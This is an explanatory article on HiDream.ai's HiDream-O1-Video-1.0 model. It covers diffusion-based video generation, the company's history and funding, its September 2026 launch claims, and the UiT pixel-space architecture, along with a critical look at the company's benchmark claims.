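# HiDream-O1-Video-1.0, HiDream.ai's model for generating video with sound

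## How video generation models work, and who HiDream.ai is

HiDream-O1-Video-1.0 is a video generation model, a program that turns a written instruction, an image or an existing clip into new video. The Chinese company HiDream.ai announced it on 15 September 2026 and shortens the name to HiDream V1; the Chinese press also writes HD-V1. It makes clips of 5 to 20 seconds at 1080p (1920 by 1080 pixels) with synchronized sound. The market was already crowded. ByteDance's Seedance 2.5 and MiniMax's H3 had come out on 31 July, and Alibaba's Wan 3.0 about a month later (司库财经, 2026, *一家AI初创公司，凭什么跻身全球视频模型第一梯队？*, a column on the Chinese technology site DoNews).

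### From noise to a clip

Most current video generators are diffusion models, which means that they produce images, video or sound by removing noise from random data in many small steps. Training works on spoiled examples. Developers take a real clip, blend it with random noise in a proportion they choose, and have the network estimate the way back. They did the blending themselves, so they know the right answer and can measure the error. *JoVA* (2025), a paper on generating video and sound together, writes that error as

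$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{video}} = \mathbb{E}\,\left\| v_\theta(t, C, x_t) - u(x_t \mid x_0, x_1) \right\|^2$$

Here $x_0$ and $x_1$ are the ends of a path, one pure noise and the other the clean clip, and $x_t$ is the blend at point $t$ along it. $C$ is the set of conditions, such as the text instruction. The network's estimate of the direction to move in is $v_\theta$, and the true direction is $u$. In the simplest version the path is a straight line, so $u$ is the difference between its ends. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many clips, noise samples and values of $t$, which training reduces.

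To generate a clip, the program fills an array with random numbers. The network estimates a direction, the program moves the array a short way in that direction, and the cycle repeats, often a few dozen times. Early steps tend to settle the layout and broad movement, and later steps tend to fill in the detail. The same instruction rarely gives the same clip twice because the starting numbers usually differ.

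The network that makes these estimates is now usually a transformer, which chatbots also use. It works on tokens, which are small units such as a piece of text, a patch of an image or a slice of sound. Earlier video models used another design, the U-Net, and added layers to handle time to networks that generated still images. *Improving Joint Audio-Video Generation with Cross-Modal Context Learning* (2026) traces the change to Sora, which OpenAI unveiled in 2024. U-Nets had struggled with complicated motion and long videos, and diffusion transformers gradually replaced them after Sora.

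Inside a transformer, tokens exchange information through an operation called attention. The network computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. In the version that *Where Compute Matters* (2026) sets out, each pair of tokens first gets a score, $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the lists. The weight of token $j$ in the update of token $i$ is then

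$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{i1}} + e^{s_{i2}} + \dots + e^{s_{iN}}}$$

where $N$ is the number of tokens. The updated token is the weighted sum of all the values, $\sum_j a_{ij} v_j$. The better a query matches a key, the more that token contributes. A patch with a runner's shoe in frame 200 can therefore draw on the patches with the same shoe in frame 1, and the shoe has a chance of keeping its colour.

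A text encoder, which is a separate language model, converts the written instruction into lists of numbers. The denoising network receives these lists at every step, as part of $C$ in the formula for the training error. *JavisDiT++* (2026), another system for video with sound, uses an existing encoder without modifying it, and this encoder reads at most 512 tokens. *JoVA* combines two encoders, one a language model with 32 billion parameters.

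Few systems run this process directly on pixels. An autoencoder, usually a variational autoencoder (VAE), first compresses the video into a smaller array called the latent. Diffusion runs on the latent, and the second half of the autoencoder restores the result to full size. *JavisDiT++* uses the autoencoder from Wan2.1, an Alibaba model with open weights (anyone can download its trained parameters and run it). That autoencoder shrinks each frame eightfold in both height and width, leaves the first frame unmerged, merges every four frames after it into one, and keeps 16 numbers at each remaining position.

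The exception is useful for image-to-video generation, which starts from a user's image and text. The encoder can process a still image as a one-frame video. Developers then commonly feed the image's latent to the network alongside the noisy latents, with a mask that marks the first frame as given. Alternatively, they put the clean latent in the first frame's place and have the network denoise only the rest. Either way, attention lets every later frame draw on the image. Since the image already shows what the characters and setting look like, the text mainly has to describe what happens next.

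A model can generate sound the same way. *LTX-2* (2026) generates picture and sound in one process, called joint audio-video generation. It starts with noise in an audio latent and a video latent and denoises both over the same series of steps. Decoders then turn the latents into the picture and the sound wave.

Compression lowers quality somewhat, and *Radial Attention* (2025) notes that compressing the latent too much often damages the video. HiDream.ai has dropped the autoencoder from its newest image models, whose Unified Transformer (UiT) processes text and raw pixels as tokens in a shared space, according to TMTPost's *HiDream.ai Launches 200B-Parameter Image Model, Secures Nine-figure Yuan in Funding* (2026).

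### Why video is expensive

A 10-second clip at 1920×1080 and 30 frames a second has 300 frames of 2,073,600 pixels each, or about 622 million pixels. With three colour values per pixel, that makes 1.87 billion numbers. If each pixel were a token, attention would compare about 4 × 10¹⁷ pairs in every layer of the network at every denoising step.

Wan2.1's autoencoder would reduce the 1.87 billion numbers to about 39 million, and the transformer then groups neighbouring positions into tokens. *Back to Pixels* (2026) reports 9,360 Wan2.1 tokens for a 21-frame clip at 480×832, or one token for each 16×16-pixel square in each of six compressed frames. At the same ratio, the 10-second clip has roughly 600,000 tokens and 360 billion pairs of tokens to compare. *Radial Attention* gives about 115,000 tokens for a 5-second 720p clip in Tencent's HunyuanVideo. Because the number of pairs grows with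 the square of the number of tokens, a 20-second clip needs four times as many comparisons as a 10-second one.

A video model computes attention again at every denoising step. *Kaleido* (2026), a paper on hardware and algorithms for video models, identifies the number of steps and the computation attention requires as the two main factors in the total computation. It describes attention as the harder one to reduce, because techniques for cutting the number of steps are spreading while new models aim at longer and sharper clips. One way to reduce it is to let each token attend only to $M$ neighbours, which lowers the computation from $N^2$ to $N \times M$. But *Where Compute Matters* warns that purely local attention may lose information needed to preserve an object's identity and to handle fast motion and objects passing behind one another. In *Kaleido*'s tests, naively removing links between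 tokens produced broken motion and flicker.

Less compression does not always require more computation, though. *Back to Pixels* tests a model called PixVid that does not merge frames. At 480×832, it has 3.5 times as many tokens as Wan2.1 and needs 5.8 times the arithmetic (less than the square of 3.5, because only attention grows quadratically). Doubling the width and height multiplies Wan2.1's arithmetic by 6.9. PixVid's rises by only 17%, because it keeps the same number of tokens per frame and leaves the extra detail to a small add-on network. The two models then need about the same amount of arithmetic, although PixVid still takes 9% longer on the same chip, 192 seconds against 176. For a company that favours raw pixels, the amount of computation therefore depends heavily on how large a patch each token covers.

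### The company

Tao Mei founded HiDream.ai (智象未来 in Chinese) in March 2023 and is its chief executive. TechNode's *From No. 6 to More Than a Benchmark Story* (2026) gives the fullest independent profile. Mei spent 12 years at Microsoft Research Asia, then led computer-vision research at the online retailer JD.com, where he became a vice president. He was already publishing research on generating videos from captions in 2017, before the current boom. Co-founder Ting Yao is chief technology officer.

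Mei chose not to build large language models, which increasingly required thousands of specialised chips. Image and video models looked more manageable and likely to find paying customers sooner. The company developed the two side by side and tested ideas on the cheaper image model first. Mei told the Chinese outlet The Paper that this cut training costs to about a fifth of the industry average, though the average is his own estimate. The company was small for a developer of such models, with fewer than 50 staff in early 2025 and between 200 and 300 by May 2026.

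Sources disagree on where HiDream.ai is based. The World Economic Forum's *HiDream.ai* profile lists it in Beijing's Haidian district, and the company datelines its press releases from Beijing. *HiDream.ai Releases Interactive 'World Model'* (2026), from Anhuinews, an outlet in the province whose capital is Hefei, calls it a Hefei company. The company does have ties to Hefei. Its first outside investors included 15 alumni of the University of Science and Technology of China, in the city, and Hefei's state-owned industrial investment company has invested repeatedly. China Daily reported that in July 2025 Mei credited the city's business climate, investment and talent for the company's growth.

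Mei later called the team's first video model, from August 2023, "terrible". After Sora appeared, the team moved to the diffusion transformer, and in May 2024 it opened a video model of that type to the public, along with vivago.ai, a product built on it. The May 2024 date comes from a column by 司库财经 that is very favourable to the company. The team then experimented with hybrids of diffusion and autoregression, the method language models use to generate a sequence piece by piece.

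HiDream.ai became more widely known with HiDream-I1, a model for still images that it released with open weights in April 2025. Within 24 hours, the model reached the top of the image ranking of Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models. China Daily calls it the first Chinese generative model to do so.

In 2026 HiDream.ai released a series of models under the name HiDream-O1. The company calls the series omnimodal, meaning that one network handles several kinds of data, such as text, images, video and sound. The first was HiDream-O1-Image. 智东西's *21亿元押注世界模型，国家队、金融资本、产业资本同时出手* (2026) dates a large closed version to April, an open version to May and a commercial version 1.5 to June. EqualOcean's *HiDream.ai announces completion of a new round of hundred-million-level financing* (2026) instead gives 19 May as the official launch date of the closed model, HiDream-O1-Image-Pro, which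 has over 200 billion parameters, so the April release may have been a preview. HiDream-O1-World, a world model, followed on 16 or 17 August, depending on the source. A world model represents the state of an environment and predicts how it changes, including in response to actions. HiDream-O1-Embodied, for robots, came out around 8 September, and HiDream V1 followed a week later.

The company sells access to its models and builds products on them for advertising, film production and social media. China Daily reported in July 2025 that it had over 20 million users and 40,000 business customers. A year later, a company release carried by LiveNews.co.nz as *HiDream.ai Raises RMB 1.5 Billion Series C* (2026) claimed over 50 million "professional users" and more than 40,000 enterprise customers. The 50 million may include people who aren't professionals, since in May the company had described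 vivago's 40 million users as professional and individual users together.

HiDream.ai raised close to 100 million yuan in two rounds by December 2023. For 2026, 司库财经 reports three rounds, in April, May and July, worth over 2.1 billion yuan together (roughly 300 million US dollars). Two stronger sources give the same total. *智象未来完成C轮融资* (可, 2026), in the newspaper National Business Daily, also puts the July round, the Series C, at 1.5 billion yuan. *智象未来完成15亿元C轮融资，押注原生全模态世界模型* (于, 2026), in Phoenix Tech, attributes the total to the company's own disclosure, so the matching press reports appear to share a single origin.

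The April round raised just over 500 million yuan. TMTPost describes the May round only as a "nine-figure" sum, but subtracting the April round from the total leaves about 100 million yuan, the smallest nine-figure amount. TMTPost lists Co-Stone Capital among the May investors, while an EqualOcean article with the byline "AI Author" lists Shenzhen Capital Group instead.

Four investors led the July funding round, including a fund of China's National Social Security Fund and the investment arm of the state bank ICBC. The round valued HiDream.ai at more than one billion US dollars, according to 智东西. Two film investors, Shanghai Film New Vision Fund and Huace Film & TV, also joined. HiDream.ai expects such partners to supply high-quality footage as well as money, and the footage may be as important as the money for developing video models.

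HiDream.ai announced a further funding round, called C+, on the same day as HiDream V1, according to 凤凰网科技's *智象未来发布首款物理规律导向视频模型HD-V1，双榜跻身全球第一梯队* (2026). The investors were Xinwei Capital from Shanghai, Jiaozi Capital from Chengdu and, again, ICBC's investment arm. According to the company's release on the Taiwanese portal 蕃新聞, *全球AI视频模型第一梯隊再添中國力量* (2026), the money is for model research, products, computing capacity and industry applications. The release gives no amount.

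## What the company announced in September 2026

HiDream.ai presented the video model on 15 and 17 September 2026. On the 15th, Chinese technology sites ran short notices. *智象发布首款物理规律导向视频模型*, from 钛媒体 (the Chinese edition of TMTPost), appeared at 16:01, and 凤凰网科技 published a more technical notice about two and a half hours later. The two share whole phrases, so both probably draw on the same company text. On the 17th, the company issued a longer release in Chinese through Media OutReach Newswire, a press-release service. 蕃新聞 carries it with a note that the issuer is fully responsible for the contents.

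These texts show what HiDream.ai promises, but they are weak evidence of the model's quality because the company wants to sell it and was announcing new investment at the same time. The release describes a comprehensive upgrade in storytelling, character consistency, physical plausibility and synchronization, but it names no earlier model for comparison and includes no measurements of the improvement. The only results it gives for HiDream V1 are fourth and eighth place on two public leaderboards.

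In the release, HiDream.ai also says that another of its models, HiDream-O1-World, ranked first overall on WBench, a benchmark for interactive world models. A day later, 智东西's *实测智象视频模型* (2026), a favourable hands-on article, reported first place only in WBench's "Navi" sub-ranking. Both may have been true at some point, since rankings change and the release refers to past positions.

### Inputs and outputs

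HiDream V1 accepts text, images and video, and produces 5 to 20 seconds of 1080p video with sound. The release gives no frame rate, but *从海拉鲁到现实世界*, 雷峰网's 30 September comparison of three video models, reports that its clips from HiDream V1 ran at a constant 30 frames a second.

The release does not specify what the model does with a video input. It might edit the clip, continue it, or borrow a character or camera movement from it. The release also does not list sound among the inputs, although the list ends with the Chinese equivalent of "and so on". ByteDance's older Seedance 2.0 accepts reference audio, according to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

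### From a casual request to a plan

Serious users of video generators tend to write long instructions that specify the camera, lighting, action and duration, but most users type a sentence. HiDream.ai's system therefore writes the detailed instructions itself before it generates anything.

According to 智东西, which gives the fullest account of the process, a module first analyses the request to identify what the user wants. The system then calls a "multimodal understanding model", which turns the request into a structured plan, and the generator produces picture and sound together from that plan. According to the release, the plan covers shot length, scene, character state, action and expression, framing, camera movement, dialogue and background sound. 凤凰网科技 adds focal length, and 智东西 adds lighting.

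HiDream.ai has not published a sample plan. The one below is invented to show how those fields might expand the request "Dad gets home, drops his keys and the dog runs off with them".

| Field | Illustrative content |
|---|---|
| Shot length | 4 seconds, then 5 seconds |
| Scene | Narrow tiled hallway, early evening, front door open |
| Character state | Father tired, shopping bag in his left hand; young dog waiting by the door |
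| Action and expression | Keys slip from his right hand and hit the tiles; the dog grabs them and runs; he looks up, half laughing |
| Framing | The whole hallway, then close to the floor |
| Camera movement | Still, then following the dog |
| Dialogue | "Hey! Bring those back!" |
| Background sound | Keys on tile, claws on the floor, distant traffic |

Almost none of these details are in the original sentence. Writing them down once could help keep the two shots consistent, because both would start from the same hallway and the same bag in the same hand. But much of the clip is then based on guesses, so a user who pictured a carpeted flat and an elderly dog would have to try again. The company does not say in the release whether users can read or correct the plan before the video is generated.

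The company summarizes the process in two slogans. The first, "understand first, then plan, then generate", describes how the model handles a request. The second ends with aligning the result through a "multimodal reward". According to the release, the company uses the reward model in post-training, before any user types a request, so this step is not a final check on each clip.

It is also unclear whether the planner and the generator are the same network. They are separate in the company's image model. *HiDream-O1-Image* (2026), the model card on the sharing site Hugging Face, describes a "prompt agent" that reasons about layout, the subject's attributes, physical logic and any lettering, then rewrites the request as a self-contained English prompt. In the first version, the agent that runs on the user's own hardware is Google's Gemma-4-31B-it, a language model with roughly four times as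 many parameters as the 8-billion-parameter image generator. HiDream.ai released its own replacement for a later variant. 智东西's wording, in which the system "calls" an understanding model, would fit a similar arrangement for video. If the video system does work this way, some of what viewers like about HiDream V1 may come from the prompts written by a good language model, which a competitor could add without changing its video generator.

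### Letting the action set the length

Most video generators, according to the release, take a preset duration as input and fit the content to it. When the action is too short, the picture lingers after it ends, or the model fills the time with slow motion. 智东西 describes the opposite problem, in which a model set to 5 seconds speeds up a longer action to make it fit.

Either distortion also spoils the physics. An object falling from height $h$ under gravity $g$ takes $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$ to land, which for keys dropped from one metre is about 0.45 seconds. If the model stretches the motion by a factor $k$, the fall takes $kt$, and the gravity that a viewer would infer is

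$$g' = \frac{2h}{(kt)^2} = \frac{g}{k^2}$$

At half speed, the keys fall as if gravity were a quarter of its normal strength. Squeezing eight seconds of action into five makes gravity look about two and a half times its normal strength. A model that set suitable clip lengths would therefore avoid one cause of unrealistic falling motion.

HiDream V1 is supposed to choose a length between 5 and 20 seconds based on the course of events, the time the action needs and the pace of the story. The company does not explain how. An ordinary diffusion model needs the length in advance because it starts from noise with a fixed number of frames. The simplest explanation is that the planner estimates a duration and passes it on, and the plan does include a field for shot length. In that case, the system would set the length before generating any frames and could still misjudge it. A model that generated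 video piece by piece could instead check after each piece whether the action had finished. HiDream.ai has experimented with hybrids of that sort but has not disclosed whether HiDream V1 is one.

Two press tests bear on the claim. In one, 智东西 supplied a picture of a cat and a very short prompt that it judged could not fill ten seconds. The model behaved as promised in this single clip, producing a 7-second video in which the cat raised its head at a bird's call, with no long wait or extra event added to pass the time.

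雷峰网 tested three scenes with a target length of 10 seconds. HiDream V1 generated 10.07 seconds of video for both a cooking scene and a cola scene, and 7.93 seconds for a drummer. Seedance 2.5 generated 8.00 seconds every time, and MiniMax H3 generated 7.96. Only HiDream V1's length varied with the scene, which suggests that the content influenced it. But the drummer clip was about two seconds short of the target, which may be a problem for someone filling a ten-second advertising slot. It is unclear from the release whether users can set an exact length.

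### Picture and sound together

HiDream V1 models text, video and audio jointly, so that each constrains the others during generation. The release contrasts this with a "traditional" method that generates the picture first and adds sound afterwards, which can leave speech out of sync with lips and impacts out of sync with their sounds. According to 凤凰网科技, background sound and music continue across cuts, and a speaker's lip movements, breathing pauses and emotion match the voice.

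*DreamX-Creator 1.0* (2026), a paper on another joint system, notes that recent generators still often omit sound or synthesize it in a separate stage. But joint generation is no longer new among leading products. DeepLearning.AI's article describes Seedance 2.0 as already generating both video and sound in a unified system. HiDream V1 therefore has to stand out by how well its sound fits the video.

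### What "physics-guided" covers

The release's headline describes HiDream V1 as the "first" video model guided by physical laws. The Chinese phrase can mean either HiDream.ai's first such model or the first from anyone, and nothing in the text supports the second meaning.

On 15 September the company's list of physical effects was gravity, collision, inertia, the fading of light and spatial continuity. By 17 September it also included deformation and materials. If a clip of the dropped keys showed these effects, gravity would bring the keys from hand to floor in about 14 frames, at 30 frames a second. They would keep some of the man's forward motion as they fell because of inertia. They would bounce and clatter when they hit the floor, with a sound that matched its material, such as tile or carpet. A leather tag on the ring would bend. The shadow would meet the keys where they landed, and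 if the camera turned away and back, they would still be there.

The company writes that the model brings these factors into its "generation logic" but does not explain what that means. A developer could do this by connecting the generator to a physics simulator, selecting training clips that show clear cause and effect, having the planner describe physical consequences in words, or rewarding outputs that look plausible. The release comes closest to describing the last method, since physical plausibility is one of the qualities its reward model scores. The planner is another reasonable guess, because the image model's prompt agent takes physical logic into account. Neither method would require the network to represent force or mass.

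HiDream.ai claims that the model does more than imitate appearances and builds an understanding of how the world works. In an otherwise favorable article, 雷峰网 cautions that a clip consistent with common sense cannot prove that a model has formed physical knowledge that carries over to new situations.

One example from 司库财经, in a promotional column, illustrates the difficulty. In a clip of a Formula 1 car passing the camera, the engine note slides from high to low, which the column presents as the Doppler effect. The real effect has a definite size. For a car at speed $v$ heading almost straight at the listener and then straight away, with sound travelling at $c$, the ratio of the two pitches is

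$$\frac{f_{\text{approaching}}}{f_{\text{receding}}} = \frac{c+v}{c-v}$$

At 300 kilometres an hour the ratio is about 1.64, a drop of eight to nine semitones. The column gives neither the car's speed nor the change in pitch. Most footage of racing cars contains this falling whine, so a model could reproduce it from its training data. A better test would be to generate the same car at several speeds and measure whether the drop in pitch increases by the right amount.

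### What HiDream.ai left out

In its launch texts, HiDream.ai did not give a parameter count for HiDream V1, describe the training data or its source, or say how much computing power the training took. It did not link to a technical report, offer weights for download or mention a safety document, such as an account of misuse testing or of what the model refuses to generate. Any of these could exist elsewhere or appear later. The company says HiDream V1 is built on its UiT base, but not whether the video model works on raw pixels, as the image model does, or on compressed latents.

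智东西 names three research papers behind the model's training: *DMSampler*, *DiffusionCompass* and *EvoID*. It says they concern the efficiency of reinforcement learning for diffusion models, control over output quality and the consistency of a person's identity. The papers may well describe methods that HiDream V1 uses, but they are not a substitute for a report on the finished model.

HiDream.ai was more open about two earlier models. On 8 May it released the weights of its 8-billion-parameter image model under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use. Two days later it published a technical report, *HiDream-O1-Image* (Cai, Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026), which includes an overview of how the team selected its data. The company's August announcement of HiDream-O1-World, *HiDream.ai Advances Its Native Omni-Modal Roadmap*, named a paper and linked to a project page.

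Companies often keep the details of their commercial video models secret. DeepLearning.AI's article lists the architecture, parameter count, training data and training methods of Seedance 2.0 as undisclosed, so HiDream.ai's silence is in line with that of a much larger rival. Other developers do publish such details. *DreamX-Creator 1.0* describes a 7-billion-parameter generator and the stages of its training, and its developers are releasing the generator. Outsiders could examine only clips from HiDream V1, and on 17 September HiDream.ai still described the model as being in internal testing.

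## What HiDream.ai's papers show about the architecture

HiDream.ai says it built HiDream V1 on its Unified Transformer (UiT). The fullest public account of UiT is the May 2026 technical report on an image model, *HiDream-O1-Image*. The report describes what HiDream V1 may have inherited, but it does not cover video or sound generation, so it does not show what the company changed for video.

### Text and pixels in one sequence

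UiT uses a single transformer in place of a separate text encoder, autoencoder and denoising network. HiDream.ai argues that an autoencoder discards fine detail, and that a text encoder trained separately may represent words in a way that is poorly suited to pictures.

The transformer receives one sequence of tokens. The prompt enters as text tokens from a language model's vocabulary. If the user supplies a reference image, such as a photograph to edit, a visual encoder called SigLIP-2 turns it into condition tokens. The output image starts as random noise divided into square patches, and a learned layer turns the pixel values of each patch into one generation token. At the output, a linear layer converts each generation token back into a patch of pixels.

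HiDream.ai started the 8-billion-parameter version of the model from Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, an Alibaba model that reads text and images, and trained it to remove noise as well, so the same network encodes the text and generates the image.

The description "raw pixels" also needs qualifying, because reference images still pass through SigLIP-2. In their survey *Pixel-Space Diffusion Transformers*, Yan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) warn that encoders trained for recognition tend to drop variations in texture and colour. In image-to-video generation, a face or a logo might therefore drift from the original if HiDream V1 received the user's photograph only as condition tokens. Also feeding in the first frame as clean pixel patches would avoid this, but HiDream.ai has not disclosed which method it uses.

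The transformer also needs a rule for which tokens may attend to which. Language models use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones, while diffusion transformers usually let every patch draw on every other. UiT combines the two. With the tokens numbered in order, token $i$ may attend to token $j$ if

$$j \le i \quad \text{or} \quad i \text{ is a generation token.}$$

A word in the prompt can therefore draw on earlier words but not on the unfinished picture, while a patch of the picture can draw on everything. This rule keeps text processing close to what Qwen3-VL originally learned. It could also let a program compute the text's keys and values once and reuse them at every denoising step, if the extra token for the noise level comes after the text.

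The technical report does not give the patch size, which determines the number of tokens. In *feat*, a proposal to add the model to the Diffusers software library, chinoll (2026) treats the patch size as a constant. *MOSAIK* (2026) describes PixelDiT, a comparable pixel-space image model that uses 16×16-pixel patches. An image of $H \times W$ pixels has $HW/P^2$ tokens when each patch is $P$ pixels wide. HiDream-O1-Image's largest output, 2048×2048, would need 16,384 tokens with 16-pixel patches, or 4,096 with 32-pixel ones.

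### Estimating the clean picture

HiDream.ai trains the model on straight-line blends of a clean image $x$ and noise $\varepsilon$:

$$x_t = t\,x + (1-t)\,\varepsilon$$

Instead of the direction $u = x - \varepsilon$, UiT estimates the clean image, $\hat{x}$. The sampler can still work in small steps, because $x - x_t = (1-t)(x-\varepsilon)$, and so

$$\hat{u} = \frac{\hat{x} - x_t}{1-t}$$

The two estimates are mathematically interchangeable, but $u$ is harder to learn. Yan and colleagues explain that natural images occupy a small, structured part of the space of all possible pixel arrays, whereas noise spreads throughout it. Since $u$ contains the noise, a network that estimates it has to reproduce a random value for every pixel in each colour. A patch of 32 × 32 pixels in three colours has 3,072 such values, and the network would have to produce them all from a single token.

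Working with raw pixels also requires stronger noise. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so the broad layout remains visible even when noise hides each individual pixel. The average of an 8×8 block of independent noise values is typically an eighth the size of a single value. Noise eight times as strong therefore hides blocks of that size about as well as ordinary noise hides single pixels. This is probably why *HiDream-O1-Image* has a default noise scale of 8.0, according to DiffSynth-Studio's documentation.

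The training error has three parts. In outline,

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{flow}} + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{LPIPS}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{DINO}}$$

The first part measures the error in the image estimate. The other two use existing vision networks to compare the generated and real images, so they penalize a missing ear more than a strand of hair one pixel out of place. HiDream.ai added them because pixel-space diffusion captures detail well but is often poor at keeping distant parts of an image coherent. The report doesn't give the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$.

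Pre-training ran in three stages. In the first, at 512×512 pixels, the model learned to generate images from text while continuing to train on language and image understanding. According to the report, this stage scaled to billions of image-text pairs. At 1024×1024, HiDream.ai added editing and personalization, in which the model places given people or objects in a new scene. The last stage used only very large images, at 2048×2048. An image has sixteen times as many tokens in the last stage as in the first, so this order puts most of the examples in the stage where each one takes the least compute. HiDream.ai then fine-tuned the model on several hundred thousand selected samples, and afterward applied reinforcement learning with reward models.

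Some of the training images came from video. HiDream.ai used different frames of a video as before-and-after pairs for editing, and arranged frames from several clips of the same video into multi-panel pictures. A model can learn from these images what usually changes between two moments and what stays the same, but they don't show the motion in between.

The full model takes about 50 denoising steps per image. HiDream.ai trained a faster student model, called Dev, to match its results in 28. According to the model card for *HiDream-O1-Image*, only the full model uses guidance, which usually means running the network twice per step, with and without the prompt, and exaggerating the difference. The full model therefore runs the network roughly 100 times per image, compared with 28 for Dev. This saving would matter far more in video.

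### The Prompt Agent

The Prompt Agent, a separate language model that rewrites requests for the image generator, writes out its reasoning before the final prompt. In one example on the model card, the request is for Li Bai's poem "Quiet Night Thought" written on an old wall, but it doesn't include the poem's text, so the agent has to supply it. The agent outputs the new prompt, its reasoning and the knowledge it filled in as three separate fields, and only the prompt goes to the image generator.

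The technical report describes fine-tuning the agent on high-quality examples of reasoning, but the first public release directs users to Google's own copy of Gemma. The model card for a later variant, *HiDream-O1-Image-Dev-2604 for Text-to-Image Generation*, lists a replacement called Prompt-Refine, which may be the first release of the fine-tuned agent. So people who tried the first release may have used a different agent from the one in the report.

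The image model's agent resembles HiDream V1's planning step. The model also responds to 15 kinds of shot, camera angle and subject orientation, and it can draw a whole storyboard as one image. HiDream.ai presents the last two features as preparation for video, with the still image serving as a first frame.

### Benchmark results without ablations

HiDream.ai compared two versions of the model with competitors on public benchmarks. The table shows some of the results, and higher is better for all scores. The Qwen-Image scores on the two editing tests are for its editing version.

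| Benchmark | What it tests | HiDream-O1-Image (8B) | Pro version (200B+) | Qwen-Image (27B) | GPT Image 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Objects, counts, colours, positions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| DPG | Long, detailed prompts | 89.83 | 90.30 | 88.32 | 85.98 |
| HPSv3 | Predicted human preference | 10.37 | 10.47 | 9.94 | 10.21 |
| CVTG-2K | Accuracy of words in the picture | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.900 |
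| GEdit | Editing | 7.60 | 7.67 | 7.41 | 7.67 |
| ImgEdit | Editing | 4.14 | 4.51 | 4.27 | 4.73 |

These are strong results for a model with 8 billion parameters. On GenEval, its clearest advantage over Qwen-Image is in placing objects correctly (0.93 against 0.76), though it is worse at counting them (0.79 against 0.89). The Pro version has at least 25 times as many parameters but scores only slightly higher on the first four tests. Size helped more with editing, where the ImgEdit score for extracting an object from a picture rose from 2.05 to 4.35.

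HiDream.ai claims more in its text than its tables support. It says the Pro version sets a new state of the art in editing, but GPT Image 2 ties with it on GEdit and beats it on ImgEdit. Figures in the text and tables also do not always match. On HiDream.ai's own test of combining many reference subjects, the 8B model's score for scenes with 9 to 11 subjects is 7.48 in the text and 7.65 in the table.

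The comparison of sizes is also debatable. Qwen-Image's 27 billion parameters include a 7-billion-parameter text encoder, while HiDream-O1-Image's 8 billion exclude the Prompt Agent, which has 31 billion in its first public version. The report doesn't specify whether HiDream.ai used the agent in the benchmark runs. If it did, its full system was larger than Qwen-Image.

A more serious gap is the lack of ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component and measure the difference. HiDream.ai attributes the model's accurate lettering to working in pixels without an autoencoder. But it also trained the model on posters, slides and documents, and then rewarded it for legible text during reinforcement learning. Either the training data or the rewards could explain much of the lead on CVTG-2K. A fair test would train two models on the same data with the same rewards, one on pixels and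 one on latents.

*Iris-3B* (2026), a separate paper on training and converting pixel-space models, gives some reason for doubt. It found that these models did no better than latent models on image-restoration benchmarks and that they produced a faint grid. Each patch comes largely from its own token, so neighbouring patches can fail to match where they meet, whereas an autoencoder's decoder smooths across the borders. HiDream-O1-Image seems to have the same problem. The image-generation program ComfyUI, according to its documentation for *HiDream-O1-Image*, has an experimental tool meant to reduce visible seams between patches, which is on by default for the full model.

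Artificial Analysis ranks text-to-image models by blind votes, which HiDream.ai does not control. On 5 May 2026 it announced that an anonymous model called Peanut had entered the ranking in eighth place, which would make it the highest-ranked model with open weights once HiDream.ai released it. The technical report identifies Peanut as HiDream-O1-Image, but the model card credits the Dev-2604 variant. Accounts also differ on whether the commercial version ranked second or third in the world. These rankings change from week to week, so both may have been correct.

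### How many tokens a clip would need

Applying the image model's method to video multiplies the number of tokens by the number of frames. With 16-pixel patches, a 1920×1080 frame is 120 patches wide and 68 high (rounded up from 67.5), or 8,160 tokens. With 32-pixel patches, the same frame is 2,040 tokens. A 10-second clip at 30 frames per second has 300 such frames.

Alibaba's Wan models are a benchmark for how much computation is practical for developers. Their row in the table below uses the token formula from *Not All Tokens Need 40 Steps* (2026). The other rows are hypothetical designs because HiDream.ai has not published a patch size or compression method for HiDream V1.

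| Design | Tokens for 10 seconds | Pairs of tokens per attention layer |
|---|---|---|
| 16-pixel patches, every frame separate | 2.4 million | 6 trillion |
| 32-pixel patches, every frame separate | 612,000 | 375 billion |
| 16-pixel patches spanning four frames | 612,000 | 375 billion |
| 32-pixel patches spanning four frames | 153,000 | 23 billion |
| Wan's autoencoder | about 620,000 | about 385 billion |

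A video model that works on raw pixels in 32×32 patches would need about as many tokens as Wan. Each of its tokens would cover 1,024 pixels in a single frame, while a Wan token covers the same number spread over four frames. The token count alone therefore doesn't rule out a pixel-based HiDream V1.

Using 32-pixel patches for video is difficult because each token has to represent so much data. A Wan token represents 64 numbers (16 for each of four latent positions), and the autoencoder's decoder fills in the detail. A 32-pixel patch has 3,072 numbers, 48 times as many, and the image model produces all of them with a single linear layer. Even with patches this large, a 10-second clip needs about 150 times as many tokens as the largest image and about 22,000 times as many attention comparisons. A video version would almost certainly need some way to reduce computation.

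One way to reduce the token count is to use patches that span several frames. These suit a still background, but a token that covers four frames of a fast-moving hand has to represent four positions. Generating the video at 960×540 and enlarging it cuts the token count to a quarter, but the enlarging model then has to generate the detail in small lettering and distant faces. Generating 15 frames a second and filling in the rest halves the count, but it could make the physics less accurate, because two objects can collide and separate between generated frames.

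Patch size can also vary within a picture. *MOSAIK* adapts PixelDiT so that its main transformer handles patches of different sizes, which could let a plain sky use fewer tokens than a face. A small decoder keeps working on a fixed 16-pixel grid to preserve detail.

Recent research suggests that pixel-based video is feasible. *JVT* (2026) generates video from large pixel patches with a plain transformer and no autoencoder, at a quality competitive with latent models. Its tests cover generation from a category label or no instruction, which is much easier than following a detailed plan. PixVid, the model in *Back to Pixels*, converts an existing latent video model to pixels. Where UiT has a linear output layer, PixVid has a small convolutional network that works across neighbouring tokens and largely removes the pattern at their borders. Both papers appeared in November 2026, two months after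 HiDream V1, so HiDream.ai would have had to solve these problems largely on its own.

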